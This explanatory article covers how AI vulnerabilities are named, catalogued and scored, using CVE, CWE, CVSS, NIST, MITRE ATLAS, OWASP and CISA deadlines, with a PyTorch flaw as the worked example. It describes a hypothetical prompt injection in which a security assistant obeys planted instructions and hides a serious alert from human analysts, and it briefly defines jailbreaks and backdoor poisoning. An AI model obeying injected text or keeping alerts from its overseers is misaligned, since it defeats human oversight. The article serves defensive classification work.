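# How governments and companies classify AI vulnerabilities

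## What is being classified, and why the names need to be shared

Classifying an AI vulnerability means deciding whether a reported flaw in an AI system is a security vulnerability at all, what kind it is, whose product contains it and how serious it is. For ordinary software, security teams share a public list that gives each disclosed flaw one identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that cause flaws (Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE) and a severity score from 0 to 10 (Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS). These tools work well for many flaws in AI products, because AI products consist largely of ordinary software. They work less well when a sentence hidden in an email redirects an AI assistant, or when a car's vision model reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

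A few organisations do most of the classifying. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the CVE Program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of how adversaries attack AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS is needed because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary of attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes "top ten" lists of risks, including lists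 for language models and AI agents. AI companies receive reports about their own products and sometimes issue the identifiers too. For example, OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to security flaws that outsiders find in its systems (OpenAI, 2025).

Recent news has confused AI vulnerabilities with the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. The old categories work as well for a browser memory error found by a language model as for one found by a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who tracks the CVE list, counted 18,247 records from the opening months of 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year. Disclosures were already speeding up well before the newest AI models arrived, so AI does not explain all of the growth. The increase matters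 here because the people who sort these reports also have to sort reports of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

### Attack, weakness, vulnerability, incident

Reports on AI security often conflate four things that can be distinguished using an everyday software example. In SQL injection (SQL is a language for querying databases), as MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes it, the code reads an input, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database. If an online shop's search box works this way, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can make the database run a command of their choice.

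The weakness is the type of mistake, in this case building a query out of unchecked input. It isn't specific to any product, and the *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* lists it as CWE-89. The vulnerability is that mistake in one version of this shop's software, and it should get its own CVE identifier once it is public. The attack technique is typing query fragments into the box. The incident is someone's use of that technique, on a particular night, to steal the customer records.

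None of these implies the next. A weakness stays harmless if no attacker can reach it. *New to CAPEC?*, MITRE's introduction to its catalogue of attack patterns, says a weakness becomes a vulnerability when an exploit for it exists, even a theoretical one. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident, and an incident may involve no vulnerability in the product, as when a thief guesses a password.

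The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the product works). The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The *Vulnerabilities* page of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds detail to CVE records, instead defines a vulnerability as "a weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)". The difference between the definitions is small for an online shop but could be large for a language model, whose behaviour comes from trained numbers that nobody wrote as code.

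*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a company whose security team uses an AI assistant. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat intelligence, recommends how serious each alert is and starts the prepared response. An adversary plants instructions in material that the assistant will later retrieve, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The assistant follows the instructions instead of treating the material as evidence, so it downgrades a serious alert and never passes it to a human analyst.

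The same four labels apply, though less neatly. Planting the instructions is the attack technique. The weakness is the failure to keep retrieved text apart from instructions, and the vulnerability is that failure in this assistant as configured. The incident is the alert that nobody saw. People use "prompt injection" for the technique, the weakness and the vulnerability alike, so a report with that title doesn't make clear which of them the reporter has found. The problem has also come up at the CVE Program's board, whose *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a discussion of draft guidance on AI products that centered on the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses or exploits.

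A vulnerability also requires an adversary. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against treating every model error as a successful attack. They ask for a feasible way for an adversary to cause the behaviour, an explicit statement of what that adversary can do, and a violation of one of the system's objectives. If the assistant had downgraded the alert through bad judgement alone, the company would have a reliability problem rather than a vulnerability.

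### Model and system

An AI model is the trained set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus the software, data and permissions around it. In the example above, thousands of other companies may use the same model, but the software that retrieves outside material and the permission to downgrade an alert are part of the system. The distinction determines who can make which changes. Only the model's developer can retrain it, but the company that runs the assistant can start requiring human approval for every downgrade the same day.

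The CVE Program minutes record the AI Working Group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. But in January 2025, the group was still clarifying the distinctions between models, systems, architecture and parameters (CVE Program, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues use "AI system" and "AI application" interchangeably, and do the same with "ML model" and "algorithm", so readers have to work out case by case which part an attack hits.

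### The main families of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because applications combine their own trusted instructions with untrusted material in one stream of text, which the model interprets as a whole. The injection is direct when the attacker types it as a user, and indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or document that the model reads.

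A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as giving dangerous instructions. The attacker is normally the user, and the attack bypasses the developer's restriction on use, which doesn't necessarily protect anyone's data.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane.

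Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In one kind, called a backdoor attack, the attacker ties the misbehaviour to a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. The model can seem normal until the trigger appears.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the answers to reconstruct its parameters or train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as extracting details of the model's architecture or parameters, and classify it as a privacy attack.

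### What goes wrong without shared names

Defenders were the first to face this problem, in the 1990s, when each security tool had its own database and its own names for flaws. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), the paper that proposed CVE, describes one flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One database listed it as "nfs-guess", a scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about patches. Someone had to read the descriptions and judge whether all three covered the same flaw. Another flaw reportedly had 10 names and descriptions across vendors' databases, and Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) explains that administrators could not apply a fix if they could not tell which problem was involved.

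CVE solved much of this for flaws but not for products. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers still make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. This leads to false alarms and manual checking. An AI assistant makes this matching harder, because the advisory may name the model while the customer knows only the assistant's name.

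A vendor needs shared names to tell a new report from an old one. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the same forum that organisations find flaws internally and then receive the same findings from outsiders months later. If one researcher calls a flaw a jailbreak and another calls it a prompt injection, the vendor may investigate the same flaw twice. It is worse when two different flaws are reported under one fashionable name and the vendor closes the second report as a duplicate. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities, the organisations that assign identifiers, to give separate identifiers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently, and to assign one if they are unsure. It is much less obvious how to apply this rule when fifty products use the same model.

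When a regulator uses these terms, their definitions have legal consequences. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) observes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. Cisco sells security products and was presenting its own framework, but the complaint is fair. Suppose a law required companies to report every AI vulnerability within three days. A company that regards jailbreaks as a safety matter would report none of them, while a competitor that regards them as vulnerabilities might report hundreds, and the more candid company would look more dangerous. Voluntary schemes can tolerate inconsistent definitions for longer. Under the voluntary playbook that CISA and its partners issued for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a company with a narrow definition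 breaks no rule, though everyone else learns less.

Cases are hard to count when sources classify them differently. When Mann and Christey tried to count NFS vulnerabilities, one scanner had 13 checks that all pointed to the same 6 advisories, one database returned 20 entries, and another returned 4. The AI figures are no easier to reconcile. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities in the public AI Vulnerability Database and 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database. The two counts can't be read as incidents per vulnerability, because the databases collect different things. The incident database collects alleged harms and near-harms, including a pedestrian's death under an autonomous car, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The vulnerability database also includes bias and poor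 performance. One of its reports describes a model that rated the sentiment of a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country the sentence named, which is a real defect but doesn't by itself help an attacker.

Figures that seem to contradict each other may measure different things. An analysis cited by Krawczyk and colleagues placed 53.6% of 500 recorded attacks at the model level and 11.2% at deployment, whereas the working group believes most issues arise in applications. But a tally of attacks is different from a judgement about where products go wrong. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to decide what to count before counting it, and built an automated classifier to sort CVE records into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. Changing the boundaries between these groups would change their totals.

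### What makes a taxonomy good

People can agree that they are talking about the same flaw, and give it a shared name, long before they agree on its category. For this reason, Mann and Christey proposed a plain list and left the taxonomy for later. They pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. AI security needs a taxonomy as well, and four tests help in judging one.

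A classification should put each case in one place. The index in Vassilev and colleagues shows how hard this is. Prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because the headings are based on the attacker's goal and the same technique can serve all four. Those four entries share a single identifier. But model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly, has three identifiers under three headings, so two analysts could correctly file the same case under different numbers.

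Two people working separately should also reach the same answer. A survey by the CVE Program's AI Working Group suggests that they often do not when the subject is AI. The CVE Program said the survey produced "surprisingly mixed results".

A category should point to a remedy. A programmer who sees "SQL injection" knows to look for the place where input mixes with commands, and there is a known way to separate them. "Privacy compromise" may help a company decide whom to notify, but it doesn't show an engineer what to repair.

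Finally, a classification should accommodate new cases without having to be rebuilt. Zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak and the California golden bear as separate species and later merged them, and Mann and Christey expected the naming of vulnerabilities to need similar revision. However, every merger or split breaks comparisons with older records.

These tests conflict with one another. The framework of Chang and colleagues contains 40 attack techniques and 112 subtechniques. That much detail can help an analyst find the right remedy, but it also gives two analysts many more chances to disagree.

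## How software flaws are identified, grouped and scored

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in PyTorch, an open-source library for building and running neural networks. The shared system handled it without any special provision for AI, because the mistake is in ordinary code that opens files. PyTorch has long saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and some of those instructions can call other code, so a doctored model file can run an attacker's commands as soon as someone loads it. To prevent this, PyTorch's loading function has a restricted setting, `weights_only=True`, which is meant to load the model's numbers and refuse anything dangerous. Ji'an Zhou found a way to run commands on the victim's machine even with that setting on. In a report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Zhou noted that developers relied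 on the setting because they already knew the unrestricted one was unsafe.

The finding counted as a vulnerability because of that reliance. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy that Debian ships with version 2.6.0, warns that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The project doesn't count the resulting harm as a vulnerability in PyTorch. But the policy also describes the restricted setting as secure "to our knowledge". PyTorch is therefore responsible for a malicious file taking over a computer only if the setting was on, and otherwise the user is responsible.

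Other projects had relied on the same promise. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had earlier fixed a model-loading flaw by turning on the restricted setting. Their later advisory, copied in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, explains that this did not protect anyone running an older version of PyTorch.

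### One flaw, one identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) each assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are software companies that cover their own products. Others include research groups and national response teams. The CNA in this case is GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code and assigns identifiers for open-source projects.

The 2024 edition of the CVE Program's operational rules gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier. This stops a vendor from keeping a public flaw off the list by ignoring it. For flaws that are not yet public, the person asking has to go through a dispute process instead. (A newer edition exists, the CVE Program's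 *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*.)

GitHub reserved the number on 8 April 2025 and published the record on 18 April. The short copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has a title, a two-sentence account of the flaw, a product name, a link to the advisory and a range of affected versions, "< 2.6.0". Most readers need the version range. An administrator can see from it that PyTorch 2.5.1 needs upgrading and that 2.6.0 is not affected by this flaw.

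Many products contain PyTorch. Under the 2024 rules, if several products are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code, they share one identifier. Otherwise, one mistake in a popular library could lead to hundreds of records. A company that updates its copy of the library has not found a new vulnerability, and any advisory it publishes should cite the library's identifier. The vLLM developers' advisory pointed readers to PyTorch's advisory.

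In April 2025, the CVE Program, which security teams across the world rely on, nearly lost its only major funder, the US government. On 15 April, MITRE warned the program's board that its government contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment for eleven months, and several board members announced a separate CVE Foundation so that the list would not depend on a single government. The list kept running after the extension ended in March 2026, and CISA has since promised a "Quality Era" of better records.

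Other databases would not have filled the gap easily. The PyTorch flaw has its own number in GitHub's advisory database (GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6), another in a Python database (PYSEC-2025-41) and a third in the European Union's database (EUVD-2025-11856). The three entries are easy to match because they all cite the CVE number. If new CVE numbers had stopped, each database could have kept issuing its own, and users would gradually have returned to the 1990s problem of several names for one flaw.

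### The type of mistake

GitHub also mapped the flaw to a weakness type, CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". Deserialization means rebuilding an object from a saved file, and the weakness is doing so without making sure the file can't build something harmful. The label is useful because programmers have dealt with this mistake for years, in many languages, and know the usual remedies, such as limiting what a file can construct or switching to a format that holds only data. PyTorch's policy recommends one such format, safetensors, as the safest option, though also the most restrictive in what it supports.

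Even here, assigning a weakness type takes judgment. In January 2026, GitHub published an advisory for another PyTorch flaw behind the same restricted setting, again credited to Ji'an Zhou. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory because the loader did not properly check the file's instructions or whether the data's declared size matched its actual size. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists two weakness types for it, CWE-502 and CWE-94, which covers code injection. Neither covers memory corruption, the mechanism the advisory describes. A count of CWE-94 flaws in AI libraries would include this flaw and miss the first, although an attacker would use both in nearly the same way.

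### Working out the score

CVSS scores a flaw using the answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Version 3.1 has eight basic questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. Three concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, called scope, is whether the damage crosses from the vulnerable component into something under separate security control.

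NVD's analysts gave the PyTorch flaw the worst answer to every question except scope, which they marked as unchanged. Each answer has a fixed weight. "High" harm is worth 0.56, and the formula combines the three kinds of harm like this:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Multiplying by a constant, 6.42, gives the impact sub-score:

6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability is another constant multiplied by the weights for network access (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no prior access (0.85) and no user interaction (0.85):

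8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two add up to 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 9.8, which counts as "critical".

The first step combines the harms in a way that makes each additional harm add less to the score than the one before. A flaw that is just as easy to exploit but only exposes data would score 7.5. Adding full loss of integrity would raise the score to 9.1, and adding full loss of availability would raise it to 9.8. A flaw that only exposes data therefore rates "high" rather than "critical", even if it leaks every secret the system holds, and regardless of how valuable those secrets are.

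A single answer can also change a score considerably. The January 2026 flaw has the same answers as its predecessor, except that its assessors judged that a user must take part by loading the malicious file. That changes one weight from 0.85 to 0.62, which reduces exploitability to 2.84 and gives a total of 8.71, rounded up to 8.8. The flaw is therefore rated "high", while its predecessor is rated "critical". Yet both flaws require a file to be loaded, and either answer is defensible because PyTorch is a library, so whether a user must take part depends on the program that uses it. A website might automatically load any model its customers upload, while a researcher who downloads a model has to choose to open it. The one-point difference between the scores reflects different guesses about the typical user at least as much as a difference in danger.

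GitHub scored the 2025 flaw 9.3 using version 4.0 of CVSS. This version replaces the scope question with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. GitHub recorded high harm to the vulnerable system and none to other systems. If GitHub had recorded high harm to both, the score would have been 10.0. Version 4.0 also adds a question about whether the attack depends on special conditions in the target, and it divides user interaction into passive and active.

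Version 4.0 also looks up scores in a table instead of multiplying weights. It sorts the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, which experts ranked by comparing them. A flaw gets its group's score, adjusted for its position within the group. This makes scores harder to check by hand. Optional fields cover matters such as physical safety, how easily an attacker could automate the attack and how hard recovery would be, but they do not affect the score. These fields are all blank in GCVE's copy of the NVD data for the PyTorch flaw.

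The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, which CVSS does not measure. On 6 June 2026, EPSS gave the PyTorch flaw a 0.43% chance, higher than about 63% of the vulnerabilities it rates. A team that patched strictly in order of CVSS score would have put this flaw ahead of many that attackers were using that week.

### NVD's extra data, and who now goes without

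After a CNA publishes a record, NIST's analysts have traditionally expanded it in the National Vulnerability Database by adding their own score, a weakness type if one was missing, and a standard product name that scanning tools can match against a company's inventory. This took 40 days for the PyTorch flaw. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the 9.8 score and the standard name were added on 28 May 2025.

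The name shows why the work mattered. GitHub had entered both vendor and product as "pytorch", but NIST's standard name gives the vendor as "linuxfoundation", after the Linux Foundation, which hosts the project. A program comparing text strings would not match the two, though a person could easily tell that they refer to the same software.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched only priority records. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. This is consistent with the 27.9% growth that Jerry Gamblin found in published records. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024. As part of the April change, it moved the backlog of records dated before 1 March 2026 into a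 "Not Scheduled" category and stopped routinely adding a second severity score when the CNA has already supplied one.

Three groups of flaws have priority, according to AlgeriaTech: those that attackers are known to be exploiting, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it. The last group covers flaws in products with elevated privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. NIST aims to enrich the known exploited flaws within one business day.

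These rules could leave out a good deal of AI software. An AI agent that reads a company's email and runs commands would arguably count as critical software, since it has both privileges and access to sensitive data. A small library that converts model files between formats would probably not get priority unless a federal agency used it. AI developers often adopt new tools before any government office does, so a flaw in a popular new tool could stay at the lowest priority during the months when most people are installing it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws and lets anyone who notices one request enrichment by email.

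How much this matters depends on the CNA. GitHub had already supplied a score, a weakness type and a version range for the PyTorch flaw, so without NIST, users would have lost only a second opinion and the standard name. Other records need more correction. In early February 2026, OSV's entry for the second PyTorch flaw listed the affected Python package as "pytorch" and gave only two version numbers, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. Developers install the library as "torch", so a scanner that relied on this entry alone would have missed the flaw.

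### From a score to a deadline

In 2021, CISA started a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, usually called the KEV list, which includes only flaws that attackers have used. In a typical notice, CISA (2026) added four flaws on 18 August, in products from Microsoft, Broadcom and Apple, "based on evidence of active exploitation". The PyTorch flaw was not on the list according to OpenCVE's copy of its record, which was last changed in December 2025.

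The list identifies urgent flaws but doesn't help with the many more that nobody is known to have exploited. For those, CISA uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a number. "Stakeholder-specific" means that different organisations can use different trees, since a software maker deciding what to repair faces different choices from a hospital deciding what to patch.

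CISA added its answers for the PyTorch flaw 18 minutes after GitHub published the record. It had found no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact was total. These terms are defined in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. "Automatable" means that attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering the flaw. "Total" means that attackers gain full control of the software or can read everything on the system.

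Since June 2026, those answers have determined legal deadlines for US civilian agencies under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces two earlier orders. The 2019 order used CVSS ratings, allowing 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones on systems connected to the internet. The 2021 order used the KEV list, allowing two weeks for recent flaws on the list and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Deadlines now depend on whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, whether the attacker gains partial or total control, and whether the affected machine is publicly exposed. CISA publishes the first three answers for every CVE identifier, according to its *BOD 26-04* (2026), and each agency must determine the fourth for its own machines.

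For a flaw like PyTorch's, which an attacker can automate and which gives total control, CERT/CC's table sets these deadlines:

| | Machine not publicly exposed | Machine publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the KEV list | 60 days | 3 days |
| On the KEV list | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |

The table doesn't use CVSS scores. An agency could leave a flaw unpatched until the next major upgrade, even if it gave an attacker total control and had a CVSS score above 9, as long as the flaw wasn't on the KEV list, the machine wasn't exposed and the attack couldn't be automated. Taking a machine off the public internet can extend the deadline, and adding the flaw to the KEV list shortens it at once. Tenable says the strictest deadline covers every flaw on the list that gives total control, but CERT/CC's table allows 14 days if the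 machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated.

The aim is to focus effort on the flaws that matter most. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that when CISA tried the method on one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. The case for being selective is strong, because a Verizon study cited by CISA officials found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days.

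It is less clear whether agencies can patch anything in three days. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do it, and he expected three-day deadlines to come up often. CISA's 1% figure comes from a single agency, so it isn't enough to settle the question. The agencies' full obligations begin on 7 December 2026. The same date applies to cloud companies that sell to them, because FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for certifying cloud services, has made matching rules compulsory. Under FedRAMP's rules, a company must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. The rules also cover AI companies whose certified services run in the cloud.

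The exposure question, whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network, fits the PyTorch flaw poorly because the victim downloads the malicious model file. A researcher's workstation inside an agency may be unreachable from outside and still be the most likely place for someone to open a stranger's model, yet the table gives it 60 days. A doctored email reaches an AI assistant in much the same way.

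The directive also depends on CVE numbers, because CISA attaches its answers to them and the KEV list is organized by them. A flaw in an AI system that never receives a CVE number has no published answers and no place on the list, so the table cannot give it a deadline, even if attackers are exploiting it heavily.

### What the PyTorch flaw made easy

These steps all worked because the people involved could take certain properties of the flaw for granted. The first was that it was a discrete mistake. The restricted loader accepted something it should have refused, and an engineer could find the faulty code and change it. When an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email, there may be no single faulty part to change, because the same trained parameters also let it follow legitimate instructions.

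The affected versions also had numbers, so "below 2.6.0" refers to the same versions for every user and will still do so in ten years. However, a company that offers a model over the internet can change the model, the hidden instructions it receives or the filters around it without customers installing anything, and sometimes without announcing the change. A record could give the model's name and a date, but a reader might have no way to obtain that version and check.

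Anyone with an unpatched copy of PyTorch could test Zhou's finding and expect the same result. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same hidden instruction may work on the third attempt and fail on the next ten. SSVC allows for some chance, since under CERT/CC's definitions an exploit has only partial impact if it gives an attacker a low probability of total control. An analyst would still need to know that probability, which can change with the wording of the attack and with every update to the model.

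The flaw also had an owner, since PyTorch's maintainers wrote the loader and could repair it for everyone, including vLLM's users. Responsibility for the assistant that obeys an email might lie with the company that trained the model, the one that wrote the software for fetching emails, or the one that let the assistant act on them without approval. Each can reasonably blame another, and the right of first refusal doesn't help much when it isn't clear whose product contains the flaw.

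A fix was available when the record came out, but it did not reach everyone at once. Debian, which maintains its own packages for older versions of its operating system, announced its update in December 2025, more than seven months later. The second flaw in the restricted setting needed another fix, in version 2.10.0, but each release fixed a specific flaw for those who installed it.

Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, CNAs are to assign an identifier even when no fix exists. Deadlines are harder to apply to flaws without a fix. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that the guidance for the new directive does not address vulnerabilities with no patch available. In ordinary software, the lack of a patch is usually temporary. But if a developer can only retrain a model so that an attack succeeds less often, it isn't clear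 what an agency would have to do within three days or how anyone would know it had finished.

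## Naming the attack and the weakness: the NIST, MITRE, OWASP and CWE catalogues

Four public catalogues could describe the attack on the hypothetical security assistant that obeyed planted instructions and kept a serious alert from its human analysts. In NIST's taxonomy, the attack was an indirect prompt injection that harmed the system's integrity. In MITRE ATLAS, it was a technique used partway through a longer operation. It would fall under the first of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list for language models. CWE lists mistakes instead of attacks, so an analyst would have to identify the builders' mistake that let the attack succeed, and several entries are plausible. All four descriptions can be correct because the catalogues serve people who do different jobs.

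### What the attacker does: NIST and ATLAS

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by five properties: the type of AI system, when the attack happens in the system's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which assigns labels or makes forecasts, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The security assistant is generative, and the attack comes after the company has deployed it. The attacker wants the assistant to do its job wrongly, can put text where the assistant will find it, and may know nothing about the model's parameters. An attacker with a copy of the parameters could calculate which change to an input would fool the model, so a defence that stops outsiders may fail against that attacker.

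Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. They pair the attacks with possible defences and explain the limits of those defences. They leave out failures that involve no adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it is broad enough to help someone plan which attacks to test a product against, or draft a policy that covers both a fraud detector and a chatbot.

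The taxonomy's index is cruder, with 23 attack identifiers grouped by system type and attacker goal. It mostly leaves out the other three properties. One of them, the attacker's knowledge, does appear in "black-box evasion", which means fooling a model without seeing inside it. This is a kind of evasion but has its own identifier alongside the general one, so an analyst could justify using either for the same attack. In June 2025, NIST added a note to its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report about an error on page x, where the index begins, and left the correction to a future revision.

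ATLAS breaks an adversary's operation into stages. A tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Its case studies describe the techniques used in real incidents and in researchers' demonstrations. A case study of the security assistant might begin with the adversary learning which sources the assistant reads, continue with the planted text and end with the missed alert. A security team could go through those steps and ask where it would have noticed something wrong. A NIST identifier is less useful for this because it refers to a single attack in isolation.

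ATLAS has grown quickly. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies. These came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its members in 2024. The project expanded coverage of language models and AI agents, which can take actions with little human oversight. It also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, so a bank deciding what to monitor this year can set aside speculative attacks. The project also wrote playbooks for teams that want to rehearse an attack. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

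### What to worry about first: OWASP

OWASP ranks only ten risks, so a developer can read the whole list in one sitting. The 2025 edition mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with design decisions and outcomes. "Excessive agency" is the design decision to give an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Misinformation is an outcome that may involve no attacker. The security assistant would fit under both prompt injection and excessive agency, because it could downgrade an alert without anyone's approval. This overlap does little harm in a list of priorities, since each heading gives the team something useful to fix, but it would be a serious fault in a system meant to put each vulnerability in a single category.

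The 2026 list moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026). The move makes sense because companies now let AI systems send messages and run commands, and the same injected instruction does more damage when the system has more permissions.

The reordering also means that an OWASP number is a rank, not a permanent identifier. Training data poisoning ranked third in the 2023 edition, supply chain risks in 2025 and excessive agency in 2026. A reference to the third OWASP risk is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the year.

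### What the builders got wrong: CWE

CWE is for developers and the people who write vulnerability records. Version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, added the catalogue's first part devoted to AI, which consists of a view and two categories. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience, and a category is a heading that groups some of those entries.

View 1448 covers weaknesses that are unique to AI products or common in them. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are ordinary software mistakes, including CWE-502 (unsafe rebuilding of saved objects), which GitHub chose for the PyTorch flaw. The other four make up category 1446, for weaknesses specific to AI. Version 4.20 added no new weaknesses, so MITRE was arranging existing entries.

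Two of the four AI-specific entries concern inputs. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle altered inputs, and CWE-1427 covers prompts in which a language model cannot tell a user's text from the developer's instructions. Of the other two, one concerns a model's output and the other its settings.

CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product uses a generative model's output without properly checking it against the intended security, content or privacy policy. Suppose an attacker gets a website's AI assistant to write an answer that contains a script, and a visitor's browser runs it. The company can't control exactly what the model writes, but it can remove scripts from answers before displaying them. That remedy follows from both CWE-1426 and CWE-79, cross-site scripting, a much older entry that covers any web page that displays untrusted input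 without making it safe. View 1448 contains both entries. CWE-79 is probably the better choice here, because an engineer can learn from it exactly what to do, and the fix is the same whether a person or a model wrote the script.

CWE-1426 is broader than most software weaknesses because its definition mentions "content policy". A company that fails to filter abusive replies from its chatbot could have this weakness even if nobody can steal data or interrupt the service. Whether the flaw is also a vulnerability depends on whether the company's content policy counts as a security policy.

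CWE-1434, "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters", covers the settings that control how a trained model chooses its output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Top K limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely options, and top P limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A product has the weakness if its settings cause an "unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". MITRE says this could create a vulnerability if the product uses those outputs in security-critical decisions.

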